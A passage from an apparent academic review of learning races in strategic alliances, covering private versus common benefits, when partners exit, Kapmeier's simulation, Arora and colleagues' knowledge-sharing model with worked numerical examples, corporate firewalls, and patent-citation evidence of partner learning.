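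The ratio also does not show which firm can learn faster. The conglomerate has more to gain from the skill, but it may have sent engineers who do not understand the work, while the specialist has sent people who have worked on similar problems for years. In Hamel's terms, the ratio helps to explain a firm's intent but not its receptivity or its partner's transparency. *Differential Gains Between Partners in Joint Ventures* makes a similar distinction between a firm's potential for earning private benefits and its ability to extract them. At NUMMI, the joint plant was a small part of either owner's business, so both GM and Toyota probably had high ratios. That would suggest that both had good reason to learn, but it would not show which would learn more.

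The ratio does not show how much a firm's learning would hurt its partner. The conglomerate's nine other markets may have nothing to do with the specialist's business. The specialist has only one other market, but that could be where the conglomerate makes most of its money. The conglomerate might then be more worried than the specialist, even though its ratio is nine times as high. To decide how much know-how to protect, firms need to consider which markets a partner would use it in, as well as how many.

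The ratio also treats private and common benefits as separate amounts, when taking one may reduce the other. Arslan argues that whether a firm takes a private benefit depends on how much of the potential common benefit this would destroy. Suppose a firm's private use of the skill makes its partner so wary that the firm's common benefit falls by 4 million a year. The conglomerate gains 45 million privately, so it would still be 41 million better off. The specialist gains only 5 million privately, so it would be 1 million better off, or no better off if the common benefit fell by the full 5 million. Arslan found that partners hold back from taking private benefits when the alliance has a large potential common benefit and they expect to share it equally. A firm may therefore be able to discourage a race by making the joint work more valuable, without hiding anything.

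A large common benefit can also tempt a firm to free-ride, or take its share while leaving the work to others. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) point out that this temptation can arise when an alliance's benefits are available to every partner. A free-rider might send its weakest engineers and wait for the results. A firm with a low ratio of private to common benefits has little reason to race, but it may still contribute little if it expects its partner to do the work anyway.

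Managers would also find the ratio hard to calculate. They can list a partner's markets, but they rarely know what a skill will be worth in each one before anyone has tried to use it there. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, found the concepts interesting but argued that relying on simple economic models had left the framework somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. Khanna and colleagues also suggested reasons why firms might not behave in the way their own theory treats as optimal. The ratio is probably more useful for comparing two partners, or two designs for the same project, than for predicting what a particular firm will do.

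The calculations above also assume that a firm makes a single decision about the whole alliance, but it can reconsider every month. Before the conglomerate has learned the skill, its main reason to take part is the extra 45 million a year it could gain. Once its engineers know enough to use the skill elsewhere, it can earn that money without the alliance, and only the common benefit gives it a reason to stay.

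## When does a partner stop cooperating and leave?

A firm that stays in an alliance after it has finished learning ties up engineers and managers it could use elsewhere. Khanna and colleagues modelled how partners behave before and after one of them finishes learning. According to Kapmeier's *Dynamics of Interorganizational Learning*, they concluded that a firm considers the common benefits and its own private benefits when deciding whether to continue, and ignores what its partner can earn privately.

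### What each firm spends on learning

When partners can earn only common benefits, they plan their spending together. That spending rises from one stage of the project to the next but stays level within each stage. Kapmeier takes this pattern from Khanna and colleagues and from a 1987 model by the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a project has two stages, each with an even chance of success, and is worth 100 if both succeed. Ignoring costs, its expected value is 25 at the start and 50 after the first stage. Suppose extra engineers would raise the chance of completing the current stage by ten percentage points. They would add 5 to the project's expected value in the first stage and 10 in the second, so the partners can justify spending twice as much on them in the second stage. Both the project's value and the spending stay constant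 within a stage.

By contrast, a firm that can earn only private benefits ends the alliance as soon as it has learned what it wanted to learn, according to Kapmeier. If its partner is the same kind of firm, each has to worry that the other will finish first and stop teaching it. Both then have a reason to spend more and learn faster, which is the purest form of a learning race.

Most alliances offer both private and common benefits, but a firm that has finished learning can gain only its share of the common benefits by staying. If the ratio of private to common benefits is high, the firm then has comparatively little reason to stay. Kapmeier writes that a higher ratio makes a firm's management more interested in continuing the alliance, which is plausible while the firm is still learning.

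### An illustration: 12 months and 18 months

These figures are also invented. Firm A needs 12 months to learn what it wants, and firm B needs 18. Staying in the alliance costs each firm 1 a month. A's private benefit is 20 and B's is 15. Neither firm can finish learning without the other or earn anything from a half-learned skill. The common benefit is 13, with 4 going to A and 9 to B, but they get it only if both finish learning.

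At month 12, A has learned everything it wanted. It cannot recover the 12 it has spent, and it can collect its private benefit of 20 whether it stays or leaves. A therefore compares only the cost and benefit of staying. Six more months would cost 6 and bring in 4, its share of the common benefit, so A leaves. It would have stayed if its share had been more than 6.

When A leaves, B has spent 12 and is still six months short of a skill it can use. The table compares this outcome with three others.

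| What happens | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The firms never form the alliance | 0 | 0 |
| A leaves at month 12 | 8 | −12 |
| Both stay until month 18 | 6 | 6 |
| B speeds up and both finish by month 15 | 9 | 1.5 |

If both partners stay to the end, they make a combined gain of 12. If A leaves at month 12, they make a combined loss of 4, but A is 2 better off than if it had stayed.

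B can work this out before it signs. If it can do nothing about A's departure, it should decline to join, because gaining nothing is better than losing 12. The alliance then never forms, although both firms would have gained from completing it.

B could also speed up. A will wait for a share of 4 as long as waiting costs it less than 4, so B is safe if it finishes by month 15. Suppose B can do that by sending more people, which raises its cost to 1.5 a month. It then spends 22.5 and earns 24, for a gain of 1.5. If its cost rose above 1.6 a month, B would do better to stay out. B would prefer to take 18 months and hurries only because A is fast, not because it wants to leave early or outlearn anyone.

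A less friendly option is for B to slow A down. If B's engineers answered A's questions less fully, so that A also needed 15 months, A would have only three months to wait and would stay until month 18. B would gain 6, much more than it gains by speeding up. But A might notice and answer fewer questions in return, and then B would need longer too.

The firms could avoid this by dividing the common benefit differently. If A got 7 and B got 6, A would stay, and both would do better than if A left. They need to agree on the split before they start. By month 12, B has spent 12 that it cannot recover and stands to gain another 18 if A stays, so A could demand most of that 18. If A took 15 of it, B would lose 9 on the whole alliance, even though it had finished learning.

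In general, A stays if its share of the common benefit exceeds (*c* + *d*) × *w*, where *c* is the monthly cost of staying, *d* is the private benefit A gives up each month by staying, and *w* is the number of months it must wait for B. In the illustration *d* is zero, because A can use its new skill while it waits. If A's engineers could not introduce the skill elsewhere until they left the alliance, and the delay cost A 2 a month, six months of waiting would cost 18 instead of 6.

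This formula qualifies the conclusion that a firm can ignore its partner's private benefits. A can ignore B's private benefit because it does not affect A's calculation at month 12. But B has to predict how long A will wait, which depends partly on *d*, and *d* comes from A's private benefit. The firm that expects to finish second therefore needs to know more about its partner than the firm that expects to finish first. Kapmeier relied on the original conclusion to model only one of the two parent companies, and left open whether a fuller model would need both.

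### Why firms leave too late or too early

Other work on alliances offers several reasons why a firm might depart from the course that Khanna and colleagues treat as optimal.

One reason is that firms notice their own progress late. In Kapmeier's simulation of an alliance with only common benefits, the partners reach their goal in about week 17 but do not realise it until about week 20, and they keep adding people in the meantime. Another reason, Kapmeier argues, is that people who have worked together for a long time stop questioning their routines, so they are slow to adjust when results fall short.

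Contracts can also keep a firm in an alliance it might otherwise leave. *Breaking Up is Never Easy* (Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra, 2008), which draws on 29 interviews with executives, advisers, alliance managers and lawyers, describes a joint venture that the airlines BMI, Lufthansa and SAS formed in 2000 to run routes from Heathrow and Manchester. SAS lost about 55 million US dollars on it in 2005, and both SAS and Lufthansa considered leaving, but the agreement fixed the end date at 2008. The drug company AstraZeneca had the option to leave a research partnership with three universities every two years. It stayed for all seven years despite poor performance, because the agreement did not define the expected results clearly enough to trigger an exit.

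An agreement that makes leaving too easy can also weaken the partners' commitment. BellSouth had a 1991 alliance with TeleSciences, which supplied a billing system for BellSouth's mobile phone business. Either company could end the alliance with 30 days' notice, and Gulati and colleagues blame this clause for the low commitment and poor results that followed.

The paint-equipment maker Sames ended up in much the same position as firm B. In 1997 it agreed to develop water-based painting equipment for a large Japanese carmaker, which informally promised a major contract but formally committed itself only to buying two test units at cost. Sames moved engineers from France to Japan and neglected other customers. In 2001 the carmaker pulled out and gave the large contract to another supplier. Sames had spent more than $5 million that it could not recover and filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards.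 This account comes from a Sames executive, and the carmaker might tell it differently. But nothing in it suggests that the carmaker learned to make paint equipment, so a partner can be abandoned without having lost a learning race.

Gulati and colleagues recommend that partners agree at the start how hard it will be for each to leave, and under what circumstances. They would make leaving hard for both when the alliance depends on skills that only these two firms have, and harder for the partner that depends less on the other. In the illustration, a charge of 3 for leaving before B had finished would have kept A in until month 18, because A would lose only 2 by staying. The same charge would do harm if the project turned out to be hopeless, as the airlines' experience suggests. Gulati and colleagues would let both partners leave easily in that case.

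### A simulation of two firms seeking patents

The illustration assumes that A cooperates fully until month 12 and then leaves. In practice, a firm may withdraw gradually, and its partner may react before it leaves. Kapmeier used system dynamics to simulate this process for two technically advanced firms that form an alliance to produce patents. System dynamics represents a situation as a set of feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity again.

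Six loops drive the simulation. Three of them concern the joint work:

- Each patent leaves fewer to find, so the scientists become less productive.
- Progress towards the goal motivates the scientists.
- The firms assign more people when the goal is far away and fewer as it gets close.

The other three loops concern how the firms treat each other. In the first, each firm tries to match the number of scientists its partner provides. Kapmeier supports this with a real alliance between an American and an Indian firm. The Indian firm withdrew a considerable part of its resources, the American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended soon afterwards. The second loop is called "When we know enough for ourselves we don't tell them anything anymore". The third is reciprocity, in which scientists who find their colleagues less open become less open themselves.

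In the baseline run, the firms start in week 5 and aim for 30 of a possible 45 patents, 15 for each firm. Either they have no private goals, or gatekeepers (employees who control what knowledge leaves the alliance) stop them from using the joint knowledge elsewhere. Knowledge builds up fastest around week 17, when the scientists have completed about 60% of their tasks. The firms then begin moving people to other projects, and they reach their joint goal in about week 30.

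Kapmeier then removed the gatekeepers and gave one firm a private goal of 10 patents in an unrelated business. When this firm reaches its private goal, its scientists stop sharing. The partner's scientists do the same, its managers lose trust, and both firms start to withdraw people. By then the alliance has already met its common goal, so the withdrawal doesn't affect the result. The partner has its 15 patents but almost no trust left, and Kapmeier expects the first firm to struggle to find partners in future.

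In another run the private goal is only 2 patents, and the outcome is much worse. The firm with this goal reaches it very soon, so its scientists become less open while most of the joint work remains. The partner withdraws its scientists in about week 17. The firm gets more private patents than it wanted, because knowledge continues to spill over, but the alliance produces only about 55% of the joint patents it aimed for.

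Surprisingly, the less greedy firm does more damage. By Khanna and colleagues' reasoning, a firm that wants 2 private patents and 15 joint ones has a low ratio of private to common benefits and should be a good partner. The two results differ because Kapmeier's firm follows a rule instead of comparing gains. Its scientists stop sharing once they reach the private goal, however much the firm could still gain from the joint work. A firm that compared gains would keep sharing until it had its 15 joint patents. The simulation is more convincing on timing. If a firm is going to stop sharing, stopping early does more harm than stopping late because more of the work is unfinished.

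The results are preliminary, as Kapmeier acknowledges, and the loops come from earlier literature, not from measurements of real alliances. Trust stays perfect in the baseline run because only private learning can reduce it in this model. In the run with the smaller private goal, the scale for openness goes from 1 down to −4, which suggests that the equations let openness fall below zero, and it is hard to say what that would mean. The exact figures, such as week 17 and 55%, therefore deserve little weight. The order of events is more useful, because a researcher could check whether, in a real alliance, one side's scientists first share less, the other side's scientists and managers then notice, and people start to leave only after that.

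### The dispute over simple models

Inkpen argued that simple economic models had left the 1998 framework somewhat remote from how people manage alliances. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria replied in the same issue of the *Strategic Management Journal* with *The economic modeling of strategy process* (2000). They accepted that their model was economic but argued that it was a model of strategy process. Research on strategy process studies how firms make decisions and carry them out over time, while research on strategy content studies which decisions produce good results. Process researchers have usually worked by spending time inside companies. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria borrowed the terms "clean models" for the economists' approach and "dirty hands" for this fieldwork, and proposed that the two complement each other.

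Inkpen's point is still a warning to anyone who wants to use the framework to run an alliance. The illustration needed seven figures: two learning times, a monthly cost, two private benefits and two shares of the common benefit. A manager at firm B would know the firm's monthly cost but could only guess at most of the other figures, particularly those for A. The illustration also treats each firm as a single decision-maker. In Kapmeier's simulation, scientists react to other scientists and managers react to the results they can see, so a firm could stop cooperating without anyone having decided that it should.

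The reply holds up as a defence of the method. A simple model can be useful to someone who never puts a figure into it, because it indicates what to watch for. An interviewer who might otherwise ask managers only whether they trusted their partner would also ask when each firm finished learning, whether it then sent fewer people, and what it still hoped to gain from the joint work. Answering these questions would require following alliances over time, because a single survey could easily miss the order of events. Gulati's later interviews on how alliances end show how the two approaches can complement each other. The model showed why a partner might leave, and the interviews revealed contracts that kept firms in alliances they wanted to leave.

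The two approaches are compatible, but the model's predictions may still be wrong. Even a clean model and good interviews could both indicate that partners often leave early and be wrong about the reason.

### Leaving without a race

Gulati and colleagues list the simplest reasons for an alliance to end without a learning race: the agreed term runs out, the partners achieve their goal, or the goal becomes impossible. The electronics firms Quantum and Matsushita-Kotobuki set up a joint venture in May 1997 to make recording heads for disk drives. Neither firm outlearned the other, but they dissolved it in October 1998 because other manufacturers had built too much capacity and the venture was losing more money than either owner could bear.

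Partners may also want different amounts of the same thing. In Kapmeier's simulation with only common benefits, neither firm can earn anything privately, so there is no race. A firm still withdraws its people once it has what it expected, and the partner withdraws some of its own if it finds that it is contributing more. If one firm were content with one patent and the other wanted three, the first would leave early and the second would be disappointed, even though the first had taken nothing it was not supposed to have.

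Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2021), in *Collective Progress*, show mathematically how a whole group can break up without opportunism. In their model, a team searches for something valuable, such as a better battery. Each design builds on the one before, and the quality of the latest design rises and falls at random. Every member pays for its own part of the search, and the more it pays, the more widely the team can search. A member that leaves receives the value of the best design found so far. Members hide nothing from each other, and what the others discover later doesn't affect a member that has left.

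Each member's best strategy is to leave when the latest result falls a certain distance below the best one so far. Suppose the best design scored 100 and a firm's limit is 20. If the latest design scores 80, the firm leaves. New designs build on the latest one, so the team would have to get back above 100 before the firm gained anything, and the firm would be paying the whole time.

One departure can set off others. Suppose that, after this firm leaves, the other two would each tolerate a fall of only 15, because they have less help with the search. The latest result is already 20 below the best, so they leave at the same moment. Cetemen and colleagues call this an exit wave. Luck determines when a wave comes, but the order in which members leave depends only on their costs. Members whose marginal cost (the added cost of a little more searching) is high relative to their fixed cost tend to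 leave first. Three firms could therefore abandon a project in the same week without any quarrel or betrayal.

These exits can still be harmful. Cetemen and colleagues find that members leave sooner than would be best for the team, because each ignores how much its searching helps the others. The firms that leave may also make and sell the best design separately. To a former partner, that could look much like a firm leaving once it had learned what it wanted.

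Events just before an early exit are therefore better evidence of a race than the exit itself. In a race, a firm leaves because it has succeeded in learning, possibly while the joint work is going well, whereas in the search model firms leave after a run of poor results. It would also help to know whether the firm had already begun to share less and then used the partner's know-how in its own business.

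The first firm to leave an alliance may not be the first to stop cooperating. In Kapmeier's run with the small private goal, the firm that withdraws its scientists in week 17 has been outlearned by its partner, which stopped sharing weeks earlier but still has people in the alliance. Anyone relying on a database that recorded only the date of the break-up and which firm left would blame the wrong firm.

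## Why would a firm that expects to be outlearned share anything?

If a firm expects its partner to outlearn it, it seems to have no reason to join the alliance, or to teach the partner anything once inside. Inkpen (2002), in *Learning, knowledge management, and strategic alliances*, called the idea of a race to learn "largely unrealistic" because it is unclear what would motivate the likely loser to enter. If the likely loser stays out, the likely winner has nobody to learn from.

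Zeng and Hennart (2002) objected in *From learning races to cooperative specialization* that the advice to learn much and reveal little treats the value of the joint work as already there to be divided. The value depends on what the partners contribute, and they contribute less if they expect to lose it.

Hennart's *More than intent* (2020) applies this reasoning to alliances between multinationals and small firms. If a large drug company sets up a joint venture to absorb a biotechnology firm's knowledge, the venture is unlikely to last, because the small firm either withdraws or goes bankrupt. A licence to sell the small firm's drugs may last. The large company might still set up the joint venture, since once it had the knowledge it might not mind if its partner went bankrupt.

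A firm can also be outlearned and still gain from an alliance. The distributor that could not learn to brew earned 2 million a year from its alliance with the brewer and would have earned nothing without it. A firm may reasonably share know-how with a partner that will gain much more, as long as it gains something itself. It needs to know how far behind it can fall before sharing stops being worthwhile.

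### When both firms have to agree

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, built a model to answer this. It has two firms, and the stronger one is simply the firm that would do better if the alliance broke up after they had shared their know-how. The model has four stages:

1. Each firm can do something that affects how much it will learn later, such as restricting which of its staff may see the partner's work.
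2. Both firms decide at the same time whether to share. Sharing costs them *I* in total, and each pays half.
3. If anything about the project was uncertain, the firms now find it out.
4. They either finish the project together, which earns them *V*, or part and collect their outside options.

In this model, neither firm can bind itself to share, because a court could not tell whether its engineers had explained everything they knew. Nor can either firm commit in advance to finishing the project. Each firm must therefore decide whether to share while knowing that its partner may later threaten to leave.

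If they finish the project, each firm gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left, the same rule that divided the brewer's and distributor's 10 million. Let *x* be the stronger firm's outside option after sharing and *y* the weaker firm's. After paying for its half of the sharing, the weaker firm earns

*y* + ½(*V* − *x* − *y*) − ½*I*.

It shares only if this is at least zero, which is what it would earn if neither firm shared. Doubling everything and rearranging gives the condition

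*V* − *I* ≥ *x* − *y*.

The weaker firm can accept being outlearned as long as the net value that sharing creates is at least as large as the gap between the two firms' outside options. The stronger firm's condition is easier to meet, because sharing shifts the bargaining in its favour.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *I* is 20 and the weaker firm's outside option is 0. If the stronger firm could earn 85 alone after learning from its partner, only 15 is left to divide. The weaker firm would get 7.5 and pay 10 for its half of the sharing, so it would lose 2.5 and refuses. Both firms then earn nothing from a project that would have earned them a combined 80.

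If the stronger firm instead limited its own learning, so that it could earn only 60 alone, the firms would have 40 to divide. The weaker firm would earn 20 − 10 = 10. The stronger firm would give up some bargaining power but earn 60 + 20 − 10 = 70 instead of 0.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the firms will share. If each expects the other to hold back, neither will share alone, even though both would gain if both did.

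### Nypro and Vistakon

Refusing to share doesn't necessarily end an alliance. Arora and colleagues take their main example from a Harvard case study of Nypro, which worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on single-use moulds for disposable contact lenses. The work required the two firms' engineers to solve many problems together, but Nypro's senior managers opposed attempts to integrate the engineering teams more fully.

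Nypro held several patents but protected much of its technology by keeping it secret. Its managers feared that Vistakon's engineers would learn these secrets and take jobs with Nypro's competitors. They also feared that Vistakon would use what it learned to develop another way of making lenses, which it was free to do alongside the joint project. And if the project succeeded, Vistakon would understand the company's manufacturing well enough to push down Nypro's prices in later supply contracts.

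The fear about another way of making lenses fits the model best, because an alternative technology would have given Vistakon a better outside option. The fear about prices also fits, since it concerns bargaining power, though over later contracts. The fear that engineers would change jobs fits less well. Vistakon might have gained nothing if they left, and even a sincere promise from its managers could not have stopped them from leaving.

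The alliance survived, but the partners shared less than the project could have used. SEMATECH, an American semiconductor consortium, similarly changed its research agenda when its members were reluctant to share sensitive information.

### When the stronger firm should hold back

In an extension of the model, each firm first chooses a high or a low absorptive capacity. Both cost the same, so a firm saves no money by choosing the low one. Arora and colleagues find three possible outcomes, depending on how the net value of sharing compares with the gap between the outside options.

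The table continues the example. The joint project is still worth 100 and the weaker firm's best outside option is still 0, but the total cost of sharing now varies. The stronger firm's outside option is worth 85 if it learns all it can and 60 if it restrains itself. Each pair shows the payoffs if both firms share, with the weaker firm's first.

| Cost of sharing | Net value | Stronger firm learns all it can | Stronger firm restrains itself | Outcome |
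|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.5 and 87.5 | 15 and 75 | Race |
| 20 | 80 | −2.5 and 82.5 | 10 and 70 | Restraint |
| 50 | 50 | −17.5 and 67.5 | −5 and 55 | No sharing |

When sharing costs 10, the weaker firm shares even with a partner that learns as fast as possible. The stronger firm has no reason to hold back, so both build up their absorptive capacity as much as they can. The weaker firm enters this learning race willingly, even though it will probably lose, because it still ends up 2.5 better off. When sharing costs 20, the weaker firm shares only if its partner holds back. When sharing costs 50, it doesn't share even then, and neither firm's ability to learn makes a difference.

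Inkpen's objection is therefore right about some alliances but not all. A likely loser will enter a race if the joint work is valuable enough and the gap is small enough.

Only the stronger firm restrains itself. If the weaker firm learns more, the gap shrinks, which makes sharing easier. The stronger firm can therefore also encourage sharing by teaching its partner more. Suppose the stronger firm keeps its outside option of 85 but teaches the weaker firm enough to raise its outside option from 0 to 10. The gap is then 75, less than the net value of 80, so the weaker firm shares and earns 2.5. The stronger firm earns 77.5, more than the 70 it would earn by restraining itself. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Toyota was willing to teach GM its production methods. This is plausible, but Toyota also wanted GM's help in learning to run an American plant, which might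 have been reason enough.

The model assumes that a firm can learn less without making the joint project worth less. That assumption matters a great deal to a firm deciding how strictly to limit its learning, though Arora and colleagues say that dropping it would add no insight. In the example, an outside option of 60 persuades the weaker firm only if the project is still worth at least 80. If keeping the engineers apart reduced the project's value from 100 to 75, the weaker firm would still refuse.

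### Firewalls at Cisco, Toyota and Intel

A firm can restrain itself by building a firewall, an internal barrier that keeps a partner's knowledge from the teams that could use it to compete. Arora and colleagues give three examples, and in each the leading firm limited itself.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has managed many alliances. Steve Steinhilber, a vice president in charge of them, wrote that one of the most contentious issues in negotiating confidentiality is what to do about "residuals", the general knowledge and skills that employees pick up from a partner's confidential information. Steinhilber recommended specifying what the partners would share and how they could use it. In some cases, only certain employees should see the information, and a firewall should separate them from colleagues developing similar technology independently.

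Toyota separated the division that advises its suppliers on running their factories from the division that buys from them. A supplier could then show the advisers where it was wasting money without worrying that Toyota would immediately demand a lower price. In the short run, suppliers kept much of what they saved.

Intel wanted other companies to make graphics cards and similar products that would increase demand for its microprocessors. It also wanted to sell such products itself, so any company that worked closely with Intel risked teaching a future competitor. Intel had a separate group, the Intel Architecture Lab, help these companies. According to Andy Grove, who ran Intel, the lab had no products and was not responsible for profit or loss. Intel rewarded it for the health of the whole industry around its chips.

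These examples show that firms limit how knowledge moves inside them, but not always why. Cisco's firewall also protects Cisco, which can argue that its engineers never saw a partner's designs if they develop something similar to the partner's product. Toyota's and Intel's arrangements fit the model more closely, because both companies separated the people who helped a partner from those who could profit at the partner's expense.

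### Making a promise hard to break

The weaker firm has good reason to doubt the stronger firm's promise of restraint. In the example, the stronger firm earns 70 if it keeps its outside option at 60. Once the weaker firm has shared, the stronger firm could remove the firewall, learn the rest and threaten to leave with 85, and it would then earn 82.5. The promise is believable only if breaking it would cost the stronger firm more than the 12.5 it would gain.

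Arora and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that a commitment must be visible to the other side and difficult to reverse. Intel's arrangement was fairly visible. Craig Kinnie, who headed the lab, said that the separation had to be "observable from the outside", and that burying the lab inside the product groups would damage its reputation for neutrality. An outside company could see whether the lab sold anything, but it would have found it much harder to check whether Intel's engineers informally discussed the company's designs.

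It is usually easier to build a firewall than to make it irreversible. Arora and colleagues accept that if Cisco fell out with a partner, it would probably feel free to remove the firewall and use what its staff had learned. They argue that the firewall would still help, because the knowledge would reach the rest of Cisco late. The partner would have more time before it faced competition, which would improve its outside option and worsen Cisco's. This works best where know-how loses value quickly, since a six-month delay matters little if the know-how will still be valuable in ten years.

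A firm can also make an investment that is worth much less if the alliance ends. Suppose the stronger firm builds equipment that only this project can use and would lose 25 by leaving. Its outside option falls from 85 to 60, just as it would behind a firewall, but the weaker firm can see the equipment and the stronger firm can't undo the investment. Hennart recommends that partners invest in such assets and arrange their dealings so that each is equally exposed to the other.

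In economics, a hostage is something valuable that a firm would lose by breaking an agreement. *The Impact of Structure on Cooperation and Performance in Joint Ventures* (Zeng, 1998), a survey of 49 international joint ventures, found that partners cooperated more, and ventures performed better, when both sides had given hostages. Ventures performed worse when partners protected their contributions. Both effects on performance reversed in ventures where learning was one of the aims. It makes sense that protection is more useful when a partner wants to learn, since it also limits that partner's outside option. It is less clear why hostages would do harm in those ventures. The reversal may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was small and only some of the ventures aimed to learn.

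### Why a contract may not be enough

The stronger firm could pay the weaker one to share, but, as Arora and colleagues point out, no court can observe whether it actually shares. The weaker firm could take the money and keep its know-how to itself.

A fee for ending the alliance has a similar problem. Suppose the stronger firm, with its outside option of 85, agrees to pay the weaker firm 5 if the alliance ends early. The weaker firm then earns 2.5 instead of −2.5 if it shares, but it earns 5 if it shares nothing, because the alliance fails and it collects the full fee. A larger fee doesn't help, since it adds the same amount to both payoffs. Equipment that loses value when the alliance ends avoids this problem because the weaker firm gains nothing from the loss.

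Exit charges can still keep a partner in an alliance when everyone can see which firm left and why. But in this model, the weaker firm can end the project by quietly withholding what it knows.

The firms could also agree at the start to divide the surplus unequally, perhaps through their shares in a joint venture. The weaker firm needs at least 10 to cover its half of the sharing cost, so with 15 to divide, it would share if it got at least two-thirds. The agreement works only if the firms cannot reopen it after sharing. If the stronger firm could earn 92 alone, only 8 would be left to divide, and the weaker firm would refuse to share even if it were offered the full 8, because it needs 10.

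### Going first

Gulati, Khanna and Nohria (1994), in *Unilateral Commitments and the Importance of Process in Alliances*, used field interviews and game theory to study how partners secure each other's cooperation. Some firms fear that their partner will gain more while they themselves act in good faith. Others commit before the partner has promised anything in return, an act of faith that can look irrational.

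When two firms would each share if they expected the other to, one of them can solve the problem by going first. In the example with restraint, suppose the stronger firm starts sharing before its partner has decided. The weaker firm earns 10 if it shares in return, but might earn 4 if it only uses what it has been shown. It therefore does better to share, and the stronger firm benefits from having gone first.

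If the weaker firm could earn 15 from what the stronger firm had shown it, it would do so and share nothing in return. The stronger firm would have given up 10 to help a competitor. Sharing first is therefore safest when the early contribution is of little use without the rest of the work. A firm can also start by sharing something small and see what the other firm shares in return.

### How uncertainty can help

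Arora and colleagues find that uncertainty can encourage sharing, although companies often treat it as a reason not to cooperate. In the earlier case, the stronger firm's outside option is 85 and the weaker firm refuses. Suppose that the project, instead of certainly being worth 100, has an even chance of being worth 50 or 150, and the firms find out which only after they have shared.

If the project turns out to be worth 50, the firms part, because the stronger firm can earn 85 alone, and the weaker firm gets nothing. If it is worth 150, the firms divide the 65 above what the stronger firm could earn alone, and the weaker firm gets 32.5. On average the weaker firm gets 16.25, or 6.25 after its half of the cost of sharing. It therefore shares, even though the project is worth no more on average than before, because the firms can give up the project if it turns out badly and share the gain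 if it turns out well.

This result depends on firms caring only about averages. In half of the cases, the weaker firm loses 10 while its partner leaves with something worth 85. A small company that could not survive that loss might refuse, even if the average looked good.

Uncertainty about the weaker firm's outside option can also make that firm willing to share, as long as only that firm learns the option's true value. Suppose the total cost of sharing is 24, so that each firm pays 12, and the weaker firm's outside option could be anything from 0 to 15. If both firms knew it was exactly 7.5, the weaker firm would get 11.25 from bargaining, which is less than the 12 it pays, so it would refuse to share.

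Now suppose only the weaker firm will find out its outside option, and each firm has an even chance of making a final offer. If the stronger firm makes the offer, it has to guess the weaker firm's outside option. Its best offer is 7.5, which the weaker firm rejects half the time because it can do better alone. If the weaker firm makes the offer, it can keep all of the 15 that its partner couldn't earn alone. On average, the weaker firm gets about 12.2, slightly more than its cost, so it shares. But the alliance breaks up needlessly in a quarter of cases.

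### Adding another partner

A firm may be more willing to share with a partner that has a second alliance, depending on what the third firm knows. Arora and colleagues give the example of a firm that learns about artificial intelligence from two partners. If it left both alliances, it could assign one group of engineers to image classification and the other to speech recognition, which it values less. The second partner's know-how therefore adds less to the firm's outside option than the first's.

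Suppose each alliance has the figures from the original example, but the two partners' know-how is worth 140 in total to the stronger firm, rather than 85 each. Arora and colleagues divide the gains according to how much each firm would add on average if the three joined in a random order. Each weaker firm then gets 12.5 instead of 7.5. Sharing costs 10, so each comes out 2.5 ahead and both share, although neither would have as the only partner.

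A second partner can also make matters worse if it could help the stronger firm finish the first partner's work after a break-up, because the first partner would then be easier to replace. Suppose this help is worth 15 and the two partners' know-how doesn't overlap in the way just described. Each weaker firm then gets 5 and loses another 5 on the alliance. This may be why studies have reached conflicting results on whether a firm should choose similar partners.

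### Gains that do not require leaving

All of these calculations assume that a firm must end the alliance to gain from its outside option. Arora and colleagues call such gains "rival benefits" and treat them differently from gains a firm can make while it stays in the alliance.

Suppose the stronger firm could also earn 45 by using the know-how in unrelated markets, whether or not the alliance continued. The joint value would rise from 100 to 145 and the stronger firm's outside option from 85 to 130. That still leaves 15 to divide, so the weaker firm's payoff remains −2.5. The extra 45 makes the alliance more attractive to the stronger firm and no less attractive to the weaker one. So a high ratio of private to common benefits need not deter a partner if the private benefits come from unrelated fields, such as lawnmowers, and the stronger firm can collect them without leaving the alliance.

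The assumption is harder to defend when a firm can use the know-how against its partner during the alliance. Suppose the stronger firm has restrained itself, so the weaker firm expects to earn 10, but the stronger firm then takes business worth 12 from it in another market, leaving it with −2. Making it expensive for the stronger firm to leave wouldn't help, because it can take the business without leaving. A firewall would help if it kept the know-how from the people running the competing business.

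Independent sellers on Amazon face this problem. Amazon can see which of their products are most profitable and start selling its own versions. Zhu and Liu, cited by Hennart, found that Amazon did this with 3% of their products between June 2013 and April 2014, and tended to pick the most successful. Hennart expects sellers to respond by asking for safeguards or looking for other platforms. Sellers with a unique product and another way to reach customers can protect themselves. Others may keep showing Amazon what sells because they would earn less anywhere else.

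## Do real alliances behave like learning races?

The idea of a learning race combines four claims: that partners learn from each other, that they learn unequal amounts, that at least one of them sets out to outlearn the other, and that the imbalance ends the alliance. The first two can be true without the last two. One firm may learn more simply because it has better engineers, and the two may still work together for decades. Writers on alliances often merge the four claims, perhaps because the best-known stories contain all of them. Researchers have good evidence that some partners learn and fair evidence that partners gain unequally. They have much less evidence that most firms set out to outlearn their partners, or that unequal learning usually ends alliances.

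### Do partners learn from each other?

Mowery and colleagues used patents to look for learning in 792 alliances that began in 1985 or 1986, each with at least one American firm. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a firm that is learning from its partner should cite the partner's patents more often. For each pair of partners, the researchers calculated the share of each firm's citations that went to the other's patents and added the two shares. They compared the totals for patents from 1979 to 1984 with those for patents from 1987 to 1994. They did the same for 858 random pairs of firms that had alliances, but not with each other.

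On average, partners' citations of each other rose no more than those of the unrelated pairs. But partners' citation rates changed more than those of the unrelated pairs, with some rising and others falling. In 191 of the 792 alliances (24%), the partners converged, meaning that they cited each other more than before.

Mowery and colleagues gave no figure for the share that diverged and described it only as "a substantial subset". The other 601 alliances (76%) may include many in which nothing changed, for instance because neither firm ever cited the other. The published averages do show the total amount of divergence. The average change was a rise of 0.22 percentage points, while the average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 0.77. Falls must have made up half the difference between these figures, about 0.27 points, so divergence was a little over a third of all the movement. A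 single pair, whose rate fell by 50 points, accounts for nearly a quarter of the divergence.

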